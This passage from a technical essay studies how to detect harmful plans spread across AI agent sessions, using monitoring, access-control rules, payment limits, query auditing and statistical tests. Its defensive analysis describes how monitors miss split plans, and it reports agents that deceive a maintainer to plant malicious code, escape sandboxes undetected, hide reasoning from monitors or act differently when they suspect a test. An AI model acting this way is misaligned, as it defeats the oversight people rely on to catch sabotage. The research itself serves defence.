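| Small memory | Belong to one agent's stream of messages | A written policy and a good ranking of messages | Steps that are normal for that agent |

The small memory solves only part of the problem, because each CSTM-Bench scenario already contains the right sessions. In practice, somebody would have to decide whose messages go into each memory. A company could use one memory per agent, but for a provider with thousands of customers, deciding which messages to group is most of the problem.

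In the earlier example of a plan split across a file server, a mail gateway and a bank, clustering would probably put the three steps in different clusters, since files, email and payments share little vocabulary. The inventory would connect the steps if the experts had listed this combination and all three sessions belonged to one known user. The small memory would keep each step that was unusual for the agent's role, so it would work better for a customer-support agent than for one that handles files, email and payments every day.

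None of the three designs is well suited to catching the nine payments of 4,900. Clustering would group them with the company's other payments, and each would have a suspicion score near zero. The small memory would probably leave them out, because paying suppliers is a purchasing agent's normal work. The inventory would record that the agent had paid supplier S-17, and the next eight payments would leave that entry unchanged. Recording a repeated action only once helps against copied sessions, but in this plan the repetition is the only evidence. Adding up the payments by supplier would work better than any of the three designs, and it needs no AI model or suspicion score.

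## The case for recording prompts and reasoning

A log of the nine payments can't show why the agent made them, so some researchers want auditors to also have the instructions the agent received and the reasoning it wrote before acting. Designers disagree about whether to log the reasoning, and Agent Flight Recorder deliberately omits it.

### From goal to log

Azarafrooz makes the argument with information theory. A person with a goal G writes prompts P, the agent's execution E follows from the prompts, and the log L follows from the execution:

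G → P → E → L

Each step between the request and the log can lose information about the goal. A tool may be unavailable, an access rule may block a call, or the model may refuse. If somebody asks an agent to send a customer list to an outside address and the network blocks it, the log may show only a failed connection, which could have many causes.

*Mutual information*, written I(G; P), measures in bits how much the prompts reduce a reader's uncertainty about the goal. Suppose an auditor thinks the nine payments are equally likely to be honest purchases or one divided purchase, which is one bit of uncertainty. Half the people who divide a purchase tell the agent to stay under the approval limit, and the other half write ordinary payment requests, as honest buyers do. The instruction to stay under the limit then appears in a quarter of all cases and shows that the purchase was divided. In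 the other three quarters, the chance of a divided purchase drops to one in three, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty left is 0.75 × 0.92, or 0.69 bits, so the prompts provide 0.31 bits of information about the goal. The log provides none, because it looks the same whether the purchases were honest or divided.

The *data processing inequality* guarantees this order for any chain of this kind:

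I(G; P) ≥ I(G; E) ≥ I(G; L)

The proof of the first step writes the information in the prompts and the execution together in two ways:

I(G; P, E) = I(G; P) + I(G; E | P)
I(G; P, E) = I(G; E) + I(G; P | E)

The term I(G; E | P) is the information about the goal that the execution adds for a reader who already has the prompts. It is zero because in this chain the goal affects the execution only through the prompts. The last term can't be negative, so I(G; P) is at least as large as I(G; E). Applying the same steps to the execution and the log gives the second half.

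Azarafrooz concludes that a detector should read prompts as they arrive, because no later analysis of the log can recover information lost at an earlier stage. However, the inequality concerns what a record contains, and a detector may still miss information that is there. In the harder CSTM-Bench set, the model that read every prompt missed half the attacks.

Even when an auditor has all the prompts, the log can add information about the goal, because people react to results. The chain, taken literally, implies that it can't. Suppose a user asks for a payment of 9,800, it fails, and the user then asks for two payments of 4,900. The second request looks like evasion if the first payment failed for lack of approval, but it looks sensible if the account was short of money until the next day. The prompts are the same in both cases, so the auditor can only distinguish them by the logged result.

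### Stated intent and actual output

Isak and Dressman draw nearly the opposite conclusion about prompts. People can easily disguise what they want, for instance by claiming to be students with a class project, and once they have fooled a detector that relies on stated intent, it no longer stops them. Outputs are harder to disguise, because someone who needs a working component has to obtain it whatever reason they give.

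Isak and Dressman also measured how much models depend on seeing the whole request. In 1,080 runs with nine models, they gave the same harmful tasks in a single prompt, over several turns of one conversation, or in separate sessions. The average success rate was 18.7% with a single prompt, 26% over several turns, and 37.4% in separate sessions. Refusals also became a less common cause of failure. They suspect that a model recognizes the purpose more easily when all the parts are in one context. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, were not noticeably more vulnerable to divided requests.

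The two positions fit together once it is clear that they concern different questions. Azarafrooz asks what the person wants. Isak and Dressman ask what the person now has. Write O for the agent's outputs and C for the set of components obtained. Prompts affect C only through the outputs, so the chain is P → O → C, and the same inequality now favors outputs:

I(C; O) ≥ I(C; P)

Prompts are weaker evidence of purpose when users disguise it, but they can still be more informative than the log. In the earlier example, if only one in ten of the people who divide a purchase gave the telling instruction, the prompts would carry about 0.05 bits instead of 0.31, while the log would still carry none. Isak and Dressman recommend keeping intent and capability as separate signals, because a user who gives innocent reasons can still collect everything a harmful plan requires.

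### When the agent makes the plan

Both arguments assume that a person comes up with the plan. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking abilities of two models with real internet access. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes how one agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to win over a maintainer, although its instructions had not asked for deception.

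An auditor with only the prompts would have found a testing assignment. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* recounts how the agent, in its written reasoning, at first ruled out one approach because it would cause real harm. It then went back and forth on whether it was in a simulation, and eventually wrote that "the consequences are genuine" while carrying on. This reasoning helps an auditor distinguish an agent that mistook its surroundings from one that understood them and continued.

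For a plan of this kind, the chain starts inside the model:

plan → reasoning → action → log

The prompts may contain nothing about the plan, but they help show that the user didn't ask for it. The auditor also has to rule out a third party, because an agent can pick up instructions from a web page or document it reads. The record therefore needs to include the files and tool results that entered the model's context, as well as the user's prompts.

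| Who made the plan | Where its purpose may appear | Main weakness of that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A user who states it | The user's prompts | They don't show whether the agent succeeded |
| A user who disguises it | The combined outputs, as a pattern | The pattern may have an innocent explanation |
| A third party | Documents and tool results the agent read | Many logs don't keep them |
| The agent | Its visible reasoning and notes | The agent may not write the plan down |

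The chain for an agent's own plan also has a doubtful premise, that the plan affects the actions only through the written reasoning. The inequality makes the reasoning at least as informative as the actions only if this premise is true. A model can also work things out without writing them down, and then its actions may reveal something that its written reasoning doesn't. The value of the reasoning record therefore depends on how much models still write down.

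### Unspoken reasoning and control over the text

When agents do write down what they are doing, the text is excellent evidence. In a 263-case test in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a September 2026 analysis, GPT-6 Astra caught 54% of the sabotage from actions alone and 99% from actions and reasoning together, at a false-positive rate of 1.5%. *Monitoring Monitorability* also found that monitors do better when they can see the reasoning, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor.

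This advantage depends on models needing text to solve hard problems and having little control over what that text shows. Both limitations have weakened during 2026. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on AISI's tests, that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they had expected.

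To measure unspoken reasoning, AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve without written steps and rated each problem by the time a strong competition student would need. The analysis of GPT-6 Astra's time horizon similarly used 31 benchmarks to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Astra scored 98% or more on several, so the benchmarks were too easy to show where it starts to fail. The analysts added ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would score zero on them. This reduced the estimate from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes, so their range depends partly on judgment.

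Tests of control tell a model to change its reasoning in some way, such as by answering a genetics question without writing the word "chromosome". The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.2 broke such a rule, wrote "Oops", and then broke it four more times. In March 2026, OpenAI presented this weakness as good news in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. By September, OpenAI had very different results for GPT-6 Astra, which Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports. The AISI figures in the table come from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

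| Measure | Earlier models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics without written steps, in student time (AISI) | At most about 6 minutes | About 40 minutes |
| Mixed benchmarks without written steps, in human time | 3 minutes (GPT-5.5) | Probably 15 to 40 minutes |
| Instructions about its reasoning that the model followed, at 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% (GPT-5.5 Thinking), 16.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 60.9% |

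According to 凤凰网科技, recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but they struggle to do so consistently over tens of thousands of words.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-written text affect the same two properties, which it uses as stand-ins for monitorability. Unspoken reasoning improves as *perplexity* falls, meaning the model predicts the next token better, and some architectural changes also improve it. Reinforcement learning and model-written data can increase control. The reinforcement learning result seems to conflict with the study behind the March results, in which one form of reinforcement learning cut control more than tenfold, so the effect probably depends on how developers use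 it.

The link to perplexity is the more worrying result, because lower perplexity is a main aim of AI development. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes perplexity as the company's primary measure of progress in pretraining. Developers therefore can't easily remove the cause of the problem without settling for worse models. One partial remedy is to use a smaller model that reasons at length. In earlier OpenAI work cited by the Russian business outlet Инк, such a model was easier to monitor and sometimes matched a stronger one that wrote little, though it used more computing power.

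These results don't show that models habitually hide their plans. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect, and Инк reports that in some tests the models with more control were no better at avoiding monitors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) bases its concerns largely on tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and it reports no sign of hidden codes in the reasoning. But Astra sometimes wrote far less when testers told it only that a monitor was reading. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading reasoning monitors in some tests.

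How often harmful agents reveal themselves in writing mainly affects what an auditor can infer from a clean record. If they do so 99% of the time, an auditor who finds nothing suspicious in the reasoning can lower the estimated odds of harm about a hundredfold. If they do so half the time, the auditor can only halve them. An explicit statement of a harmful plan is strong evidence in both cases. Training can also change how often such statements appear. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that developers who use the reasoning to find and fix bad behavior may put pressure on it over successive training runs.

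Split plans are hard to detect from recorded reasoning because they may need very little thought. A person could decide in seconds to keep a payment under 5,000, and even GPT-5.5 could do that much reasoning without writing it down. But unwritten reasoning is lost when a session ends, so an agent that wants its ninth session to build on the first eight has to leave something behind, such as a notes file or a message. An auditor can keep a copy of it. The exception is a plan whose steps need no coordination because each session meets the same approval rule and avoids it in the same way.

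Monitoring actions alone would not solve the problem. AISI also tested whether a monitor that saw only actions would notice a model leaving a simulated restricted environment. In the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. AISI tested a pre-release version without safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that required the most complicated actions.

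### Would detectors of human misuse catch an agent's own plan?

The live clustering, the inventory and the small memory all come from research on people who misuse agents. None of the three papers tests an agent that follows its own plan while its user asks for ordinary work, so recall in that case may be higher or lower than the papers report.

The readers in CSTM-Bench judge only the messages sent to an agent, so they have nothing to find if those messages are all innocent. The inventory is more likely to detect sabotage because it records what the agent produced, but its experts would need a list of the components of sabotage instead of those of a phishing kit. Isak and Dressman also assume that sessions are independent and exclude agents with memory, although an agent's notes may contain evidence of its plan that a human attacker would not leave.

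Grouping sessions should also be easier, because a company knows which ones belong to its own agent. The harm may be easier to inspect too. Isak and Dressman distinguish harm that a user extracts piece by piece from harm that someone deposits in a shared product such as a codebase. Sabotage of an operator's software is the second kind, so the operator can examine the result, whereas an attacker who extracts information holds the assembled result privately.

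Other differences favor the agent. It takes its harmful steps from an authorized account with a long history of useful work. The monitor may be a copy of the same model, and *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists collusion between monitor and model as one way monitoring can fail. An agent may also behave differently when it is tested. In 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

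The results of agent sabotage tests depend heavily on how capable the attacker is. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the miss rate of one monitor, which read both actions and reasoning, rose from 0.2% to 23% when AISI's researchers prepared the attacks better.

The two cases become more alike if an agent writes its plan into a notes file. The file then works as a prompt for later sessions, and a detector that reads incoming text could find the plan there if it checks the agent's own notes as strictly as a stranger's message. The cases differ most if the agent reaches the same harmful decision independently in every session and writes nothing about it.

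Researchers could directly test how much a detector relies on the user's words by holding the agent's actions constant. They could take one set of split plans and produce two versions of the records, one in which a user gives the instructions and one in which the user asks for ordinary work and the agent departs from it. Any fall in recall from the first version to the second would show the extent of that reliance. A detector that only added up payments by supplier would score the same on both.

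## The case for limiting combinations and checking the result

Some security designs guard against harmful plans without requiring anyone to infer a purpose from prompts or reasoning. They bar certain combinations of actions in advance or inspect the actions' combined result. For example, a company can add up an agent's payments by supplier without knowing who planned them or why.

### Permission that depends on history

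*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) describes an access rule that, unlike an ordinary one, decides which files an analyst may open based on what the analyst has already opened. The rule comes from finance, where one firm may advise two competing companies but no single analyst should know the secrets of both.

The policy puts each company's files in one dataset and groups the datasets of competing companies into a *conflict-of-interest class*. A user may open files from at most one company in each class. Suppose the system holds files on one bank and two oil companies, and a new analyst makes three requests.

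| Request | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Oil Company A | Yes | The analyst has read nothing yet |
| Bank A | Yes | Banks and oil companies are in different classes |
| Oil Company B | No | The analyst has read the files of a competitor |

If the analyst had started with Oil Company B, the system would have refused access to Oil Company A's files instead. To apply the rule, the system records every file that each user opens.

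Brewer and Nash attach this record to the human user rather than to the programs the user runs, because otherwise a user could read about one oil company with one program and about its competitor with another. Agent sessions raise the same problem. If the record starts over with each session, it doesn't restrict a person who keeps the results from every session.

Information can also get around the wall through a second person. Suppose one analyst has access to Oil Company A and Bank A, and another has access to Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first analyst copies Oil Company A's information into Bank A's files, the second can read it. The policy therefore lets users write to a company's files only if they can't read confidential files from any other company. This prevents the leak but severely restricts users, since an analyst who advises both a bank and an oil company can't write to either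 company's files.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a similar rule for agents. Within one session, an agent may not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and the ability to send information out or change things. An agent that has read a stranger's web page and a customer's file therefore can't send email. Each of the three stays on the session's record even after the agent loses the permission that introduced it, and subagents inherit the record. The agent can't clear the record by requesting a new session, because only a task from its owner creates one. However, the record ends when the system discards the agent's context, on the assumption that the agent's memory goes too, which isn't true of agents that keep notes files for long projects.

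*Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that such rules can work. Suppose a harmful outcome requires an action of type a and another of type b. The system records which types the agent has used in the session and refuses any action that would complete a prohibited pair. Once the agent has used one type, the system refuses the other, so no sequence of permitted actions leads to the outcome. The proof assumes that the list of prohibited pairs is complete and doesn't change during the session, and that the system decides requests one at a time. If two subagents requested a and b at the same moment, the system might approve both because it hadn't yet recorded either.

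A list of types wouldn't help with the nine payments of 4,900. They are all the same type of action, so the company would have to prohibit any payment that follows another payment. Even that rule would fail, because each payment happens in its own session, with an empty history.

### Two permitted totals that reveal a salary

Designers of statistical databases have long faced a version of this problem. Suppose employees A, B and C earn 51,000, 47,000 and 52,000. The company's database refuses questions about one person's salary but gives totals for groups of two or more. Someone asks for two totals:

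A + B + C = 150,000
A + B = 98,000

Subtracting the second from the first gives C's salary, 52,000. The database followed its rule both times. Requiring larger groups doesn't help, because in a firm of 500 the total for everyone and the total for everyone except C also differ by C's salary. Dwork makes the same point about a medical database in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, and adds that encryption wouldn't help, because the leak comes from the database working correctly.

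*Query auditing* judges each new question together with the earlier questions and answers. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, distinguishes offline auditing, which finds leaks afterwards, from online auditing, which refuses a question before it causes one. For simple totals, the auditor can use linear algebra. It writes each question as a row with a 1 for every person included and a 0 for everyone else. If adding, subtracting and scaling the rows can produce a row with a single 1, the answers expose that person's salary:

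(1, 1, 1) − (1, 1, 0) = (0, 0, 1)

Prohibiting this pair of questions wouldn't keep C's salary secret. The database might instead answer that A and B earn 98,000 together, B and C earn 99,000, and A and C earn 103,000. Any two of these answers leave all three salaries undetermined, but the three together give them all away:

C = (99,000 + 103,000 − 98,000) / 2 = 52,000

The two routes to C's salary share no pair of questions, but the theorem in *Bounded Agents* assumes that a harmful outcome requires at least one specific pair. The designers would therefore have to find every route and prohibit a pair on each.

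An auditor also can't account for everything the user knows. If A and B tell each other their salaries, either can work out C's from the total of 150,000. Two users can also ask one question each and compare answers, and neither user's history will show anything wrong.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

An auditor that refuses only dangerous questions can leak information by refusing. Shmatikov's slides include an example from Kobbi Nissim that also works with salaries. Suppose three other employees, D, E and F, earn 150,000 in total, and a user asks for the highest of their salaries. An answer of 60,000 would be safe because it wouldn't reveal what any one of them earns. The only dangerous answer is 50,000, because all three must then earn the same amount. If the auditor refuses to answer, the user can conclude that each of them earns 50,000.

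*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposed a remedy. A *simulatable* auditor decides whether to refuse a question based only on that question and the earlier questions and answers, all of which the user already knows. The user could have predicted the refusal, so it reveals nothing about the data. In the example, this auditor always refuses to give the highest salary, because one of the possible answers would be dangerous. The drawback is that it refuses even when the salaries are 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000, where the true answer would do no harm.

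How much computation auditing needs depends on the questions and the data. The linear algebra test for totals is fast, and it is already simulatable because it never looks at the salaries. But it treats every value as a number that could be anything. Shmatikov gives an example with four secret values that are each 0 or 1:

x + y + w = 1
y + z = 1
x + z = 1

These equations would have many solutions if the values could be any numbers, but they have only one with zeros and ones. In that solution x and y are 0 and w and z are 1, so the three answers reveal everything. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since there are over a billion for 30 people. Dwork calls query monitoring computationally infeasible. Researchers have still worked on faster methods for bounded versions of the problem. *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* describes earlier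 methods as slow and memory-intensive, and turns one version of the problem into a linear program. The auditor in *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* works out what each refusal reveals and counts that as known when it judges later questions.

Dwork favors adding random noise to the answers. This wouldn't work for most agent actions, because they have to be exact. For example, a bank that owes a supplier 4,900 must pay exactly that amount.

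Some rules for agents avoid the leak by default. Under the Chinese Wall policy, users can predict every refusal from the files they have opened and the list of competitors. A spending limit shared by several agents does leak information, because an agent that is refused learns that the others have used most of the budget. This is usually harmless inside a company, but it matters more if a model provider refuses one customer's request because of what another customer did.

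### Exact approvals and running totals

A company can also control what a manager's approval covers. Zhao's second condition for auditing agents is that an approval must be bound to the action's arguments, such as an email's recipient and attachment. If the independent record of an approval omits the recipient, the record is the same whether or not the manager approved sending the email to that person. Zhao concludes from the lemma on identical records that no sound rule can then find that a person approved the whole action.

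Jing built a system in which each approval covers the exact bytes that the computer will run and works only once. The original version checked only the description of the action, so a file could change between approval and use. An early version also blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval, and making each approval single-use raised this to 100%. Approvals can also go out of date. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that a changed contact or a withdrawn approval may invalidate a message that is still waiting to be sent.

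Exact approvals wouldn't by themselves expose the nine payments, because each is below the limit and needs no approval. If the company required approval for every payment, a manager might sign nine accurate requests on nine days without adding them up. Zhao warns that approving every action separately may encourage people to trust the system too readily, and suggests approvals for a defined batch. The manager could approve a total of up to 44,100 for supplier S-17 in March, for a named order. The manager would then see the total before signing, and payments to an honest supplier with daily deliveries would need one signature instead of nine.

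Cumulative limits add up payments automatically. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, limits each payment and the rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals. A monthly limit of 5,000 per supplier would stop the second of the nine payments.

The check has to work when sessions overlap. If nine sessions looked up the monthly total at the same moment, each would get zero and all nine could pay. AESP therefore checks the total and reserves the money in one step, and handles no other request until both are done.

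A budget doesn't always limit the total, though. In *AIP* (2026), an identity protocol for agents, the budget is a ceiling attached to one authorization token. The protocol leaves tracking total spending to the software that runs the agents. Nine tokens with a budget of 4,900 each would be enough for all nine payments. An auditor who finds a budget in an agent's settings should check which spending it counts and over what period.

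A limit's effect also depends on which payments it counts together. A limit per supplier would miss payments to nine suppliers with one owner. A limit of 20,000 a month on everything the agent spends would stop the fifth payment, whoever owned the suppliers, but it would also stop legitimate purchases. An agent could still stay under a monthly limit by spreading out its payments, since 4,900 a month adds up to 44,100 in nine months.

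### Reviewing everything that has changed

Sabotage usually makes harmful changes to something the operator holds, such as a codebase, a configuration or a ledger, so the operator can compare the current version with an earlier one it trusts. The comparison gives the same result whether the changes came from one session or fifty, so the reviewer can skip the hardest part of cross-session analysis, which is working out which sessions belong together and who started them.

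Suppose a company changes its purchasing agent's settings three times in March. It first lets the agent add suppliers, which saves clerical work. A week later, it lets the agent correct suppliers' bank details. Later still, someone turns off the review of first payments to new suppliers because it causes delays. Each change has a sensible reason, but a reviewer who compares the settings on 1 March and 31 March sees all three together and can tell that the agent could now create a supplier and pay it without involving anyone else.

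Misuse by a customer is harder to inspect because the customer takes the pieces away. The defender has to reconstruct the finished product from them, which is what Isak and Dressman's inventory is for.

| Split plan | What the defender still holds | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A weakness added to code in several changes | The complete code | Nothing at first |
| Permissions collected over several sessions | The current settings | Nothing until the agent uses them |
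| Nine payments to one supplier | The ledger | The money |
| A phishing kit made in separate sessions | The separate outputs, if the provider keeps them | The assembled kit |

A reviewer who sees the whole result may still miss the problem. Isak and Dressman cite MOSAIC-Bench, a test in which a series of innocuous-looking work tickets led coding agents to produce exploitable code 53 to 86% of the time. AI reviewers approved about one in four of the vulnerable changes, which is a recall of about 75%. To judge how useful the reviewers were, we would also need to know what share of harmless changes they rejected.

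The comparison also depends on the starting version. Anyone who can replace that version can hide earlier changes, so an outside witness should hold its hash, as with a log's checkpoint. If the company accepts a new trusted version as the starting point every week, no weekly comparison will show the whole of a two-month plan. Keeping the old versions allows an occasional comparison over a longer period.

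### Unforeseen combinations and blocked work

Rules against combinations cover only the dangers their writers foresaw. An agent with 50 tools has 1,225 possible pairs of tools and 19,600 sets of three, so nobody is likely to judge them all. Broad categories help because a rule against combining untrusted input, sensitive data and an outside channel covers many sets of tools that its writers never considered, though it also blocks harmless ones. Reviewing the result can catch more problems, because a reviewer may recognize a weakness that no rule describes.

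Evidence is mixed on how much ordinary work such controls block. Jing's full system reduced the success rate of attacks from 98.3% to 7.7% but refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. At that rate, a person would have to help with about one in nine harmless tasks. Much of the protection came from a restricted environment for running programs, so these figures don't measure the effect of the approvals alone.

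*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that enforcing rules need not reduce the share of tasks an agent completes. Its system, Agent-C, checks each proposed tool call against the earlier ones and makes the model try again if the call would break a rule. One rule requires a shop's agent to confirm a customer's identity before it looks up an order. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. Completion rose partly because a task counted as completed only if the agent also followed the policy. The benchmark also came with a clear written policy for its shop and airline, and a company whose staff routinely make exceptions might see more blocked work.

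If a limit sends actions to a manager instead of blocking them, as with the honest paper supplier, the company loses staff time instead of purchases.

A busy coding agent may change more in a month than one person can read, and if nine reviewers divide the work, each again sees only a fragment. Giving everything to one AI model may not solve this, since the full-log reader in Azarafrooz's tests overlooked bad sessions among many ordinary ones. Reviewers can do better by computing specific facts from the complete result, such as the total paid to each supplier or the list of accounts that can pay without approval. These calculations stay as accurate when the amount of ordinary material grows, but someone has to think of which facts to compute.

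Comparing a system's state before and after also misses some harm. If an agent gains a permission on Monday, uses it on Tuesday and gives it up on Wednesday, the settings at the end of the month match those at the start. Only a record of the changes in between would show what happened. Other harm can't be undone once it is found, because an email with customer data can't be recalled after it reaches the recipient. Zhou and Zhang recommend testing which unauthorized effects an agent's permissions still allow, as well as what the agent did. A company could then find a dangerous permission before the agent uses it. It could also hold large payments and outgoing attachments for a day, so that a reviewer sees them together while there is still time to stop them, but this would delay legitimate payments and emails too.

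## When weak evidence adds up

Supporters of cross-session analysis assume that even innocuous-looking steps give weak evidence of a harmful plan, and that this evidence adds up when a monitor reads the steps together. Limits on totals don't need this assumption, since a company can add up payments that each look normal. There is some direct evidence for the assumption. When testers attacked Brown and colleagues' clustering monitor, it flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. More text within the same conversation improved detection only up to a few thousand tokens.

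When each step in a log gives only weak evidence of a harmful plan, how much evidence the steps give together is partly a mathematical question. The answer depends heavily on whether the auditor knows which steps to combine.

### The likelihood ratio

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly an observation favors one explanation over another. For an agent's step, it is the probability of the observation if the step belongs to a harmful plan, divided by the probability if the step is ordinary work. In an earlier example, 10% of payments in split plans fell just under the approval limit, compared with 4% of ordinary payments. A payment just under the limit therefore has a likelihood ratio of 10/4, or 2.5, which is weak evidence. If payments are independent, the ratios multiply, and nine such payments have a combined ratio of 2.5⁹, or about 3,800.

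Adding is easier than multiplying, so statisticians usually take logarithms:

log LR(x₁, …, xₙ) = log LR(x₁) + … + log LR(xₙ)

A positive term favors the plan, and a negative one favors ordinary work. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, comparing the likelihood ratio with a threshold gives the fewest possible misses at a given false-positive rate. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) uses the lemma as the starting point for tests on streams of data.

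### Twenty steps, alone and together

Suppose a monitor gives every step a suspicion score. Scores for ordinary steps follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A harmful plan has 20 steps, whose scores have the same spread but a mean of 0.8. All the scores are independent. The log likelihood ratio of a score x is then:

log LR(x) = 0.8x − 0.32

A typical step in a harmful plan scores 0.8, but about 21% of ordinary steps score higher. A step with that score has a log likelihood ratio of 0.32, so it multiplies the odds of a harmful plan by only about 1.4. Twenty such steps have a combined log likelihood ratio of 6.4, which multiplies the odds by about 600.

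An auditor who judges each step alone and accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm over 20 ordinary steps has to set the score threshold at 3.29. A plan step exceeds it only 0.64% of the time, so the chance that at least one of 20 plan steps does is 1 − 0.9936²⁰, or about 12%. If the auditor instead adds up the 20 scores, the total for ordinary steps has mean 0 and standard deviation √20, or 4.47, so the same false-alarm rate gives a threshold of 10.4. The plan's total averages 16 and exceeds that threshold about 89% of the time.

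Now suppose the 20 steps are somewhere in a log of 2,000. If the auditor adds up everything, the plan still contributes 16, but the standard deviation is now 44.7 and the threshold is 104. Recall drops to about 2.5%. The table shows the cases in between.

| Steps added up | Ordinary steps among them | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 89% |
| 40 | 20 | 58% |
| 100 | 80 | 23% |
| 200 | 180 | 12% |
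| 2,000 | 1,980 | 2.5% |

With 180 ordinary steps mixed in, adding the scores works no better than judging the right 20 steps one at a time. The monitor and its scores are the same in every row, so the entire gain comes from knowing which steps belong together.

The auditor doesn't need to know in advance which group is harmful. Suppose the 2,000 steps come from 100 actors with 20 steps each, and one actor is carrying out the plan. If the auditor totals each actor's scores and keeps the chance of any false alarm at 1%, the threshold rises to 16.6 and recall is about 44%. Addario-Berry, Broutin and colleagues (2009), in *On combinatorial testing problems*, compare this case with one in which any 20 steps could be the plan. About 4 × 10⁴⁷ groups are then possible, and some will have high totals by chance. In a log of 2,000 ordinary steps, the 20 highest scores add up to about 53, far more than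 the plan's 16.

Partial knowledge of how steps connect can also help. *Searching for a trail of evidence in a maze* (Arias-Castro, Candès and colleagues, 2008) studies weak signals along an unknown path through a network. On a regular grid, a long enough random path can be detectable even if the signal at each point is very faint, though it may be impossible to identify the path. In a branching tree, where the number of possible points doubles at every step, reliable detection requires a mean shift of at least about 1.18, however long the path is. Both networks have the same number of possible paths of a given length, but the grid's paths run through far fewer points. This suggests that a record of which step led to which helps an auditor more if it leaves few steps that could belong to the plan.

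### Tests that add evidence as it arrives

An auditor who waits for all 20 steps learns about the plan only when it is complete. *Sequential tests* update the total after every step and can stop early. The best known comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. It adds up log likelihood ratios until the total crosses an upper boundary, which raises an alarm, or a lower one, which clears the activity. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, gives the boundaries for a false-positive rate α and a miss rate m:

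upper = log((1 − m)/α)  lower = log(m/(1 − α))

For a 1% false-positive rate and an 11% miss rate, the boundaries are about 4.5 and −2.2. The test reaches a verdict on steps from a harmful plan after about a dozen steps on average, instead of 20, and on ordinary work after seven or eight. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer steps on average.

Wald's test assumes that all the steps are of one kind, but an agent may do ordinary work for weeks before a plan begins. The *CUSUM* procedure, short for cumulative sum, allows for this by never letting its total fall below zero:

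Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log LR(xₙ))

In this invented stream, the plan begins at step 4.

| Step | Score | Log likelihood ratio | Wald's total | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | −0.80 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.08 | −0.72 | 0.08 |
| 3 | −1.1 | −1.20 | −1.92 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.88 | −1.04 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.3 | −0.08 | −1.12 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 1.20 | 0.08 | 2.00 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 2.40 |

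By step 3, the running total in Wald's test has nearly reached the lower boundary, where the test would have cleared the agent just before the plan began. CUSUM's total can't fall below zero, so the earlier innocent steps don't hold it down, and it rises as soon as the plan begins.

A lower CUSUM threshold detects changes sooner but gives more false alarms. In an example by Xie and colleagues, the mean rises by only 0.1 after 500 observations. A threshold of 2 detects the change 60 observations later, while a threshold of 1 gives a false alarm at observation 112. For the plan with mean 0.8, their approximate formula gives an average delay of about 29 steps if the auditor tolerates one false alarm per 10,000 ordinary steps, so a 20-step plan would often be over before the alarm.

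Neither test solves the problem of mixed steps. With the formula above, the CUSUM total tends to rise only if more than half the steps belong to the plan. If only one step in a hundred does, the ordinary steps keep bringing the total back to zero.

An auditor who checks the total after every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. One solution is to raise an alarm only when the likelihood ratio reaches 100. If the work is ordinary, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1%, however often the auditor looks. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses tests of this type, which remain valid even if the auditor uses earlier results to decide what to sample next. In the 20-step example, this rule would catch about 75% of plans before they finished, compared with 89% for a single test at the end.

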